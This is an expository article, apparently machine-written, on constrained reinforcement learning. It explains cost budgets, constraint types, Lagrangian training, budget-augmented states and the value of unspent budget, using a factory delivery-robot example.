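# Remaining cost budget as an instrumental resource for constrained reinforcement learning agents

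## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost budget

Constrained reinforcement learning trains decision-making software to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a safety cost under a limit. The cost might measure collisions, time spent near moving machinery, or wear on a motor. The limit usually applies to the total cost rather than to each action, so it works like a budget. The software can take some costly actions, and using less of the budget now leaves more for later. Software that has access to the remaining budget can treat it as a resource to save and later use to earn reward.

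### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns by acting and observing the results. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the *state* $s_t$, which contains all the information relevant to what can happen next. It picks an *action* $a_t$ and receives a number called the *reward* $r_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward.

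A robot carries parts between stations in a factory. Its state includes its position, its load, the open orders and the time, and its actions are steering and speed. It earns reward for each delivery and loses a little each second. Each ten-minute round is an *episode*, in which the robot leaves the depot and acts for 600 one-second steps before a new round starts. The number of steps in an episode is the *horizon* $T$.

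In tasks with no natural end, designers shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ as much. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For a task with a known horizon, like the robot's round, $\gamma$ can be 1.

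The *value function* is the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

The best action in a state is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, which most algorithms in the field are based on. An agent may therefore choose to wait, because an action that earns nothing now can still be the best one if it leads to a valuable enough state.

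### Adding a cost

Suppose the robot's shortest route between two stations runs along an aisle where forklifts work. The factory can tolerate brief crossings but not long stays. Its engineers could subtract a penalty from the reward for each second in the aisle, but they would have to guess the size of the penalty, and it would only indirectly control how long the robot spends there.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, keeps the two quantities apart. A Markov decision process is the set-up just described, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost function $c(s,a) \geq 0$ and a limit $d$, the *cost budget*, which Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, call the safety budget. For the robot, let the cost be 1 for each second in the aisle and 0 everywhere else, and let $d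 = 10$. The total cost of a round is

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)$$

which here is just the number of seconds spent in the aisle.

One reason designers allow some cost is that they cannot always write the limit as a rule about single actions. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the example of wear and tear on a robot's components. Every movement wears the joints a little, so the limit has to apply to the accumulated wear rather than to any particular movement.

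Designers can discount costs as they do rewards, but the same act then counts for less late in the episode than early, which is odd for safety. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) leave cost undiscounted in the version of their problem meant for engineering, arguing that future threats often matter as much as present ones. Each second the robot spends in the aisle likewise counts the same.

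### Four ways to state the limit

"Keep the total cost within 10" is ambiguous because $C$ varies from round to round. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to make such a limit precise. Four kinds of limit are enough here.

An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average over episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \leq d$$

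One of the most popular forms of constraint limits expected cost to a budget $d$. Wachi and colleagues point out that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so existing algorithms can handle it with little change. Single episodes may exceed $d$ as long as others fall below it.

An *almost-sure constraint* must hold in every episode, with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(C \leq d) = 1$$

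Sootla and colleagues motivate it with aircraft: a landing that succeeds with probability 0.99 may not be good enough.

A constraint on *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) sits between the two. At level $\alpha$, CVaR is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of episodes, and the constraint holds that average to $d$. The exact definition, which Chow and colleagues take from finance, is

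$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{u}\left\{u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(C-u)^{+}\right]\right\} \leq d$$

where $(x)^{+}$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The minimum falls at the *value-at-risk*, the smallest level that $C$ stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ near 0 gives roughly the plain average, and pushing it towards 1 gives roughly the worst case.

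A *hard mask* removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices, so the robot could never steer into the aisle. The closest constraint in the survey limits the cost of every step to a threshold of zero with probability one, which leaves the agent no cost budget to use. Engineers often build such a rule as a *shield*, a separate program that checks each action before the agent executes it and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Tomashevskiy (2026) explains in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of each action's cost and at least one admissible action in every state the agent reaches.

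Suppose one policy produces ten equally likely kinds of round, with costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 30 and 40 seconds, while a steadier policy spends 9 seconds in the aisle every time.

| Limit, with $d = 10$ | Uneven policy | Steady policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 9, passes | 9, passes |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ | 35, fails | 9, passes |
| Almost sure | worst round 40, fails | worst round 9, passes |
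| Hard mask on the aisle | enters in six rounds of ten, fails | enters every round, fails |

The uneven policy's CVaR is 35, the mean of its two worst rounds, 30 and 40. The formula gives the same result, since the value-at-risk is 8, the average excess over 8 is 5.4, and $8 + 5.4/0.2 = 35$. A limit of 10 on the value-at-risk alone would have allowed this policy, even if the worst round had cost 400. Chow and colleagues object to value-at-risk because it does not measure how large the costs are beyond the chosen quantile.

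For a fixed $d$, a policy that meets the almost-sure constraint also meets the CVaR constraint at any $\alpha$, and one that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the expected-cost constraint. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure formulations usually give more safety but less reward.

Uneven policies like this one can be optimal under an expected-cost constraint, so good training will not necessarily avoid them. Suppose a round offers only one choice: cross the aisle, which uses 20 seconds of the budget, or take a detour that uses none of the budget but earns 10 less reward. Always crossing would exceed the limit of 10 seconds, while never crossing would give up reward and leave the budget unused. The best policy crosses with probability one half, which brings the average to exactly 10 seconds, although half of its rounds use twice the budget. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation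 in Constrained MDPs*, state the general result: the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random, whereas an ordinary finite-horizon problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

### Putting a price on cost

The usual way to train under an expected-cost constraint is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the training process find the size of the penalty. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost. The method looks for

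$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The number $\lambda$, the *multiplier*, is a price per unit of cost. Training repeats a short loop:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and record rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to earn more of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. Compare the batch's average cost $\bar{C}$ with $d$, and update the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar{C} - d))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

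When the average cost is above budget, the penalty weight on cost rises, which makes costly actions less attractive to the agent. When the average cost is below budget, the weight falls, but never below zero. Recent systems still build on this approach, including *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents.

In the one-choice round, crossing earns 10 more reward than the detour and adds 20 to the cost, so it is the better choice whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.45 with $\eta = 0.01$, and the policy adapts fully after each update, the robot always crosses in the first batch. The average cost is 20, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.55. The robot then always takes the detour, the average cost falls to 0, and $\lambda$ returns to 0.45. This cycle repeats forever, so the long-run average cost is exactly 10 even though every batch averages either 20 or 0.

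In real training the policy changes gradually, but the swings still occur. In a task from Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Stooke and colleagues recorded cost and multiplier rising and falling in waves a quarter of a cycle apart. They attribute this to the update rule, which makes the multiplier a running sum of past gaps between cost and limit. The multiplier therefore keeps climbing until cost is back under the limit, and by then it is too high. They damped the waves by adding terms for the current gap and its rate of change. Some oscillation remained, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller to reduce it.

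What the multiplier responds to matters more for how a policy uses its budget. The standard Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, updates the multiplier using only the mean cost per episode relative to the budget (*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, 2026). A batch with the uneven policy's ten costs has a mean of 9, so the multiplier goes down, even though two of the rounds went far over 10. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy whose average cost is within the limit, the exact solution for the multiplier is zero, so cost below the limit is not penalized. In practice the multiplier falls gradually, but this still pushes the policy towards using its allowance.

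### Violations and overruns

The literature uses "violation" in two senses. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the CMDP as limiting "costs incurred from constraint violations", so a violation there is an act that incurs cost, and some violations are allowed within the limit. Stooke and colleagues use the word for the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit $d$, so any violation in their sense breaks the constraint.

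A *violation* is an act that incurs safety cost, whether or not the budget covers it. An *overrun* is the amount by which total cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 10 seconds, a round with 8 seconds in the aisle has 8 seconds of violation and no overrun, while a round with 30 seconds has an overrun of 20. The steady policy commits violations in every round but satisfies even the almost-sure constraint, so an agent can obey its safety constraint and still do something unsafe. This is impossible only if the budget is zero or a hard mask covers every costly act.

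The total also leaves out which violations the agent chose and when. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang et al., 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to each step on which the robot is closer than a set distance to an obstacle, so a step just inside that distance has the same cost as a near-collision. Suppose a dash through the aisle takes the delivery robot ten seconds, its whole budget for the round under an almost-sure constraint. In the first minute, the dash would save a few seconds of driving. In the eighth minute, if the main corridor is blocked, it would save an entire delivery. The budget allows only one dash. A robot that can see its remaining budget must therefore decide in the first minute whether to use it or save it, and either choice satisfies the constraint. This raises the question of whether a capable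 agent will save its limited violations, and for what.

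## Putting the remaining budget into the agent's state

The delivery robot's state doesn't record how many seconds it has already spent in the aisle, so a policy that maps this state to actions has to treat the aisle the same way whether the robot has its whole budget left or none of it. The usual remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. Some versions of this idea track a different quantity, and the choice matters because an agent can save some of these quantities for later but not others.

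### Why the ordinary state can be too little

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022), which introduces a training method called Simmer, illustrates the problem with a robot that must cross a hazard region to reach its goal. The cost grows with each unit of time the robot spends in the region. Two paths through the region satisfy the constraint, and they cross at one point. A robot that reaches this point on one path and leaves on the other can break the constraint, so the right path out depends on how the robot got there.

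Suppose the budget is 10, the green path costs 8 before the crossing and 2 after it, and the blue path costs 2 before and 8 after. Either path costs 10 in total, but arriving on green and leaving on blue costs 16. If the robot reaches the crossing on green in some rounds and on blue in others, and the state holds only its position, the only policy that never exceeds the budget is to leave on green every time. When the robot arrives on blue, it then finishes with 6 unspent.

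Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, describe an even smaller case. The agent's first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a free action, which earns 0.5, and a costly action, which costs 0.5 and earns 1. The paper prints a budget of 0.5, which the first step alone can exceed, but the example works with a budget of 1. If the total cost must almost surely stay within that budget, the agent should take the costly action when the first step cost nothing and the free action otherwise, which earns 0.75 on average. A policy that doesn't observe the remaining budget sees the same state in both cases. It must always take the free action and earn only 0.5, because any chance of taking the costly action would sometimes bring the total cost to 1.5.

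*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) proves that policies that don't depend on past cost can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

All of this assumes that the cost limit applies to every episode. If the constraint is on expected cost instead, a policy doesn't need the remaining budget. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) cite a theorem from Altman's book that policies over the ordinary state can match the expected totals of any policy with full memory, if they can choose actions at random. This works because expected totals depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Suppose the robot reaches the crossing by each path in half the rounds and picks its exit by a coin toss. The four equally likely totals are 10,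 16, 4 and 10, which average 10, the same as if the robot had followed each path to its end.

Sootla and colleagues nevertheless argue in the Simmer paper that the remaining budget is often crucial under average limits too. This conflicts with Altman's theorem if it is a claim about the best achievable policy. It holds for policies that aren't allowed to randomize. Always leaving on blue averages 13, which is over the limit, and always leaving on green averages 7, which leaves budget unused. It may also hold for training, which their experiments test.

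### From a constraint to a state variable

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", turns a problem with an almost-sure constraint into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to a 2005 control-theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski, who tracked the control effort left for steering a known system. The derivation below uses a *safety discount* $\gamma_c$, which weights a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma_c^t$, so all costs count equally when $\gamma_c = 1$.

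1. **Turn one limit into many.** Costs are never negative, so the running total never falls. The final total is within $d$ exactly when every partial total is:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma_c^{k}\, c(s_k,a_k) \leq d \quad \text{for every } t$$

2. **Track what is left.** After the act at step $t$, the remaining budget is

$$w_t = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma_c^{k}\, c(s_k,a_k)$$

This is awkward as a state variable, because the amount that an act subtracts depends on the time through $\gamma_c^{t}$.

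3. **Rescale it.** Define $z_t = w_{t-1}/\gamma_c^{t}$, with $z_0 = d$. Then

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_{t-1} - \gamma_c^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

The next $z$ depends only on the current $z$, state and action, not the time step, so we can add $z$ to the state of a Markov decision process. Rescaling $z$ by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so $z$ is negative exactly when the agent has exceeded its budget.

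4. **Replace the constraint with a penalty.** The agent receives

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \geq 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large number. (Sootla and colleagues minimize a task cost and substitute $+n$ for it, which amounts to the same thing.)

With $\gamma_c = 1$, $z$ is the remaining budget. With a smaller $\gamma_c$, any unspent budget grows by a factor of $1/\gamma_c$ at each step, which affects when the agent benefits from saving it.

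The pair $(s,z)$ is the budget-augmented state, and the problem no longer has a separate constraint. Its Bellman equation is

$$V_n^*(s,z) = \max_a \left\{ \tilde r_n(s,z,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_n^*(s',z')\right] \right\}$$

An action that incurs a cost lowers the remaining budget $z'$, which can reduce the value of everything that follows. The agent can therefore weigh the reward from a violation now against the reward the same budget could bring later, which it could not do with the ordinary state.

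A wrapper around the environment can do all this by appending $z$ to the agent's observations and changing the reward, without changing the learning algorithm. Since the budget enters only as the starting value of $z$, a designer can give one trained policy different budgets by changing that value.

Here is a three-step episode with $d = 10$, $\gamma_c = 1$ and $n = 100$. At each step the delivery robot can take the aisle, which earns 3, or the corridor, which earns 1 and has zero cost. The aisle takes 6 seconds at step 0 and 5 seconds at step 1.

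| Step | $z$ before acting | Route | Cost | Reward received | $z$ after acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | aisle | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | aisle | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | corridor | 0 | −100 | −1 |

The total is −94. Taking the corridor at step 1 would have given $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$. If the robot had taken the corridor at step 0, it would have reached step 1 with $z = 10$, and the aisle would have been the better route. So the best action at step 1 depends on $z$.

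The second trip through the aisle causes the overrun but still earns the full reward of 3, because the formula checks $z$ before subtracting the current cost, so the penalty starts one step later. This hardly matters in an endless task, but in a finite episode the robot could overrun on the last step and never receive the penalty. Code for finite episodes should therefore check the updated $z$.

### What the Sauté theorems guarantee

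Sootla and colleagues prove that, for problems without randomness, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian and infinite-penalty versions have the same optimal policies. For problems with randomness, they prove that the Bellman equation holds at any finite $n$ and that an optimal policy needs only $s$ and $z$. As $n$ grows, the optimal values converge steadily to those of the infinite-penalty problem. If that problem has an optimal policy with a finite objective, that policy is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint.

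The results for finite $n$ and for the limit rest on fairly mild assumptions. The task costs are bounded and have no awkward jumps, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and a small change in state or action changes the distribution of the next state only slightly.

These results do not guarantee that a trained agent will stay within budget. With a finite penalty, the optimal policy may still risk an overrun if the extra reward exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a shortcut on the second-to-last step earns 1 extra unit of reward and has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an overrun. With $n = 100$ and one penalized step left, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. The probability-one guarantee applies only to the infinite-penalty problem, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large $n$ may approximate that problem badly in some settings. The theorems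 also describe optimal policies, which training may not find, and they do not rule out overruns during training.

### The smallest balance that is safe

In Sauté RL, the agent has to learn from penalties how low its remaining budget can safely go. Castellano and colleagues compute this minimum safe budget directly. In their setting, each step causes zero or one unit of damage, and the total damage in an episode must never exceed a budget $\Delta$. The state includes the remaining budget $K$, which is $\Delta$ minus the damage so far.

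Their simplest example has two actions. Going left earns a unit of reward, causes a unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the episode. With a damage limit of $\Delta = 5$, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy without memory that goes left with any positive probability will sometimes go left six times, so the only safe policy without memory always goes right and earns nothing. If the limit applies only to expected damage, the best policy without memory goes left with probability $5/6$, and about a third of its episodes exceed five units of damage.

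For each state and action, Castellano and colleagues define the *minimal budget* $k^*(s,a)$ as the smallest balance with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of never overrunning, if it acts carefully afterwards. It satisfies

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \left[ D(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \right]$$

where the maximum runs over every next state that has a positive probability, and $D$ is 1 if damage can occur on the way there and 0 otherwise. The maximum prepares for the worst outcome, and the minimum assumes the most careful response to it. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly leads to $k^*$. In the example, going right needs a balance of 0, and going left needs $1 + 0 = 1$.

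A policy is safe exactly when it takes only actions whose minimal budget is no larger than $K$. This separates the part of the balance the agent can spend from the part it has to keep. If every route out of the robot's current position could cause up to two units of damage, the robot can spend only 3 units of a balance of 5 on something else.

The equation needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how probable they are, and this makes $k^*$ cheap to learn. Given a simulator that can start from any state, it is enough to sample each state-action pair

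$$N \geq \frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

times, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\mu$ is the probability of the rarest possible outcome and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing one. For 100 states, 4 actions and $\mu = \delta = 0.01$, that comes to about 1,590 samples per pair. The weak point is $\mu$. Rarer dangers need proportionally more samples, and if the simulation never produces a certain kind of damage, the computed minimal budget leaves it out.

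### Anytime constraints and the difficulty of exact planning

McMahan and Zhu study a more general problem, in which costs can take any size and can be negative. An *anytime constraint* keeps the running total within the budget at every step:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t} c_k \leq d \ \text{ for every } t\right] = 1$$

When costs are never negative, this constraint is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint on the total, by the first step of the Sauté derivation. The two differ when some actions restore budget. McMahan and Zhu's example is a car that burns fuel on the road and refills at stations. With a budget of 10, costs of 6, 6 and −4 total 8, which is within budget, but the running total reaches 12 after two steps, so the car would run out of fuel before it could refill.

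Their state contains the cumulative cost, which carries the same information as the remaining budget. They build the set of augmented states forwards from the start, where the cumulative cost is zero. At each step they add the combinations of state and cost that the agent can reach through actions with no chance of immediately exceeding the budget. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the enlarged problem, and the result is optimal. Randomizing has no advantage here, unlike under an expected-cost constraint.

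Adding the remaining budget to the state is difficult because the budget can take many different values. Suppose that at each step the agent can take or leave an item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. Maximizing reward within the budget is then the knapsack problem, which is known to be hard. The anytime problem is therefore NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness, so there is likely no algorithm that solves every case efficiently. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so the usual fallback of accepting a slightly lower reward does not help.

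Allowing a small overrun makes the problem much easier. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, so many different totals become the same. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the budget by no more than a chosen margin. The method is efficient as long as the number of budgets is fixed and no single cost is enormous. In their tests, the exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem, while the rounded version solved a 100-step problem in two seconds with a 10 percent margin.

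A designer who cannot accept any overrun can run the rounded method with a slightly smaller budget, but the reward may then drop sharply. Chen and colleagues give an example with three actions that cost slightly less than the remaining budget, exactly the remaining budget and slightly more, and lead to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. A tiny change in the remaining budget changes which of these actions the agent can take.

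Adding the budget also multiplies the number of states the agent nominally has to learn about. If the robot's budget runs from 0 to 10 whole seconds, each ordinary state becomes 11 augmented ones, and a second budget of the same size makes that 121. Chen and colleagues point out that the cost of an action does not depend on the remaining budget, so a trip through the aisle at one budget level provides data about the aisle at every other level. With an algorithm that uses this, the bound on the reward lost while learning grows only slowly with the size of the budget. Computing the policy still takes a lot of work, which grows exponentially with the number of budgets.

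Their setting differs in that an overrun ends the episode and the agent keeps the reward it has already earned. McMahan and Zhu object that this gives the agent an incentive to choose unsafe actions. Near the end of an episode, the agent has little future reward to lose, so a profitable overrun can be its best move. Sauté RL avoids this as long as $n$ is large enough and the penalty applies at the last step.

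### Allowances of expected cost

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) adds to the state an allowance $\beta$, a limit on expected future cost. It builds on a 2016 proposal by Boutilier and Lu for policies whose budget a designer can change during use. At each step the policy chooses an action and the next allowance $\beta_a$, which is the same whichever state comes next. Unlike the methods so far, this one never subtracts the cost that actually occurred.

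To choose well, the policy looks for the highest expected reward among options whose expected cost is within $\beta$. The answer is often a random mixture. If one option has expected cost $q_1$, below $\beta$, and a more rewarding one has expected cost $q_2$, above it, the policy takes the more rewarding one with probability

$$p = \frac{\beta - q_1}{q_2 - q_1}$$

For the earlier choice between a free detour and a 20-second crossing, an allowance of 10 gives $p = 0.5$ again.

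The example from Chen and colleagues shows how an allowance differs from a realized balance. The policy starts with an allowance of 1. The first step has an expected cost of 0.5, so the policy can set the next allowance to 0.5, which is enough for the costly action. It then takes that action whether the first step cost 0 or 1, so the total is either 0.5 or 1.5, which average 1. The first step's realized cost doesn't change the next allowance, but the policy can still plan to incur little cost now in return for a larger allowance later.

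Carrara and colleagues prove that the optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation adapted to allowances. Ordinary value iteration converges because each pass brings any two candidate value functions closer together. With two or more actions, the adapted version can push them further apart, so neither convergence nor a unique solution is guaranteed. It did converge in their experiments on spoken dialogue and simulated driving, and they conjecture that this is because the value functions there were smooth enough.

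*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses a budget to remove actions before the agent chooses. The method learns from a fixed set of recordings, such as ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be dangerous. It first estimates $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest possible expected future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, ignoring reward. With a budget of $\delta$, the agent may take only actions for which $Q_C^*(s,a) \leq \delta$. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes reward over the remaining actions, with no multiplier to tune.

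This resembles the rule of Castellano and colleagues, but the threshold is an expected cost instead of a worst case. If nothing is random, the two costs are equal and the agent can track its exact balance with the same update as in Sauté RL. If outcomes are random, an agent that tracks its exact balance can run out of permitted actions. Suppose the budget is 5, and an action has no immediate cost but leads with equal probability to a state where the minimum further cost is 8 or to one where it is 0. The expected cost is 4, so the rule permits the action. If the agent lands in the first state, its balance is still 5 and no action is permitted.

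Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget differently in random environments:

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Here $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state onward. The fraction is the slack, the amount by which the budget exceeded the minimum that the chosen action required. With $\gamma = 1$, the slack in the example is 1, so the budget of 5 becomes 9 in the expensive state and 1 in the other, and the average stays at 5. The agent can build up slack by choosing actions with a lower expected cost, but not by happening to land in the less expensive state.

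Under this update the agent always has a permitted action, and its expected cost stays within the original limit, though single episodes can still exceed it. The rule can also exclude some policies that satisfy the limit, which may slightly reduce reward. In a small grid world with known dynamics, Brahmanage and Kumar found that the method matched the optimal policy when movement was deterministic and fell slightly short when movement was noisy. Across three groups of standard tasks, 38 tasks in total, the average cost for each group was 57, 67 and 81 percent of the limit.

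### Which quantities an agent can save

The table compares these designs with two others that Sootla and colleagues discuss, one for CVaR constraints and one that puts the Lagrange multiplier in the state.

| Design | Quantity in the state | Does a lucky low cost leave more for later? | Can the agent gain by holding back? | Type of limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sauté RL | Realized balance | Yes | Yes | Almost sure, as $n$ grows |
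| Damage budgets | Realized balance | Yes | Yes | Almost sure |
| Anytime constraints | Realized cumulative cost | Yes | Yes | Almost sure, at every step |
| CVaR state | Realized balance from a learned starting level | Yes | Yes | CVaR |
| Budgeted policies | Allowance of expected cost | No | Yes, by planning ahead | Expected cost |
| Budget-conditioned reachability, random version | Minimum expected cost plus slack | No | Yes | Expected cost |
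| Multiplier in the state | Price per unit of cost | It lowers the price | Training does not reward it | Long-run average |

In the CVaR design from Chow and colleagues, the balance starts at the value-at-risk level, which is learned along with the policy. The agent can save this balance like any other, but it can also overdraw it. If the balance is below zero at the end of the episode, the agent receives a known penalty proportional to the shortfall.

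Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead use a multiplier that sets the penalty on costs and keeps adjusting while the agent acts, so a period of low cost reduces the penalty for later violations. But training looks for the best policy at each multiplier value and treats that value as fixed. The agent may therefore take more costly actions after a low-cost period, but it has no incentive to keep costs low early on in order to reduce the later penalty.

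## Why unspent budget is worth something to the agent

The delivery robot earns reward for each part it delivers and loses a little for every second it takes. It earns nothing for ending a round with unused aisle time, but that time can still raise its later reward by allowing a crossing it would otherwise have to skip. An *instrumental resource* is something that adds no reward itself but raises the reward an agent can obtain later. Remaining budget is an instrumental resource, as are fuel and battery charge.

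### More budget never lowers the optimal value

Let $V(s,b)$ be the highest expected reward the agent can earn from state $s$ onward with remaining budget $b$, and let $\Pi(s,b)$ be the set of policies whose future cost from $s$ never exceeds $b$. Take a larger budget $b' > b$. A policy that never costs more than $b$ also never costs more than $b'$, so every policy in $\Pi(s,b)$ is also in $\Pi(s,b')$. The best choice from a larger set can't be worse than the best choice from part of it:

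$$V(s,b') = \max_{\pi \in \Pi(s,b')} V^{\pi}(s) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi(s,b)} V^{\pi}(s) = V(s,b)$$

An agent with more budget can always act as if it had less. The same argument works for a limit on expected cost. Boutilier and Lu prove the expected-cost case in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, for a model they built with online advertisers in mind, where the budget is money to spend on potential customers.

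The proof assumes that the budget limits cost but doesn't otherwise affect reward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a problem where this assumption fails because the budget is also what the agent stands to lose. In that problem, the optimal value falls as the budget grows when the agent is close enough to the end of the task. Suppose a gamble wins or loses 10 with equal probability, but the agent can't lose more than its budget. The gamble is worth 4 on average with a budget of 2, and 0 with a budget of 10. A safety budget doesn't have this effect as long as the reward for each action doesn't depend on how much budget remains.

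### What a unit of budget is worth

The *marginal value of budget* is the extra expected reward the agent could earn with one more unit:

$$m(s,b) = V(s,b+1) - V(s,b)$$

A violation usually uses several units at once, so the agent has to compare balances that are further apart. Suppose a violation costs $c$ and earns $g$ more right now than the best free action, and both actions lead to the same next state $s'$. From the Bellman equation, the agent should commit the violation only if

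$$g > \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s',b) - V(s',b-c)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the future value of the budget the violation uses. If the two actions lead to different states, the agent must also count the value of the difference in position, such as the benefit of reaching a station early.

Suppose the robot knows it will have two chances to cross the aisle later in the round. One crossing takes 4 seconds and earns 6 extra reward, and the other takes 6 seconds and earns 3. With less than 4 seconds of budget it can make neither crossing, with at least 4 but less than 10 it should make the 4-second crossing, and with 10 or more it can make both. The robot is now at another crossing, which takes 5 seconds and earns 2.

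| Budget now | Later reward if it waits | Later reward if it crosses | Future value used | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 9 | 9 | 0 | cross |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | wait |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | cross |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | wait |

The robot should wait if it has 10 seconds left but cross if it has 9. With 9 seconds, it can't make both later crossings even if it waits, and if it spends 5 now, it still has the 4 it needs for the better one. So under an almost-sure constraint, an agent with less budget may be right to spend more freely.

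Boutilier and Lu call a budget level *useful* if any smaller budget would give a lower value. In the example, the useful levels for the two later crossings are 0, 4 and 10. The value stays the same between these levels, so most extra seconds add nothing, while the tenth adds 3.

If the limit is on expected cost, the agent can randomize between useful levels, which replaces the steps with straight lines. The first 4 seconds are then worth 1.5 each, the next 6 are worth 0.5 each, and any more are worth nothing. Boutilier and Lu call this value per second the "bang-per-buck" ratio, and their method assigns budget to the highest ratios first. The 5-second crossing has a ratio of 0.4, so the robot should leave it until it has more than enough budget for the other two. With randomization, it would wait with 9 seconds left as well as with 10.

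When the limit is on expected cost, each additional unit of budget is worth no more than the one before. In a simulation with 1,000 customers, Boutilier and Lu found that raising the advertising budget from 1,000 to 2,000 added about 2.7 in value per unit. Raising it from 2,000 to 5,000 added 1.6 per unit, and from 5,000 to 10,000 added 0.5. These values are net of the money spent, so they aren't directly comparable to the value of a safety budget, but the pattern of diminishing returns is the same.

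### When extra budget is worth nothing

An extra unit of budget has no value if the agent already has enough for every future violation that would increase its reward, including when there are no such violations. It also has no value at the end of an episode if leftover budget doesn't carry over. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) shows that, in one budgeted problem, the value stops rising once the budget reaches about half the number of steps remaining, or about 50 units with 100 steps left.

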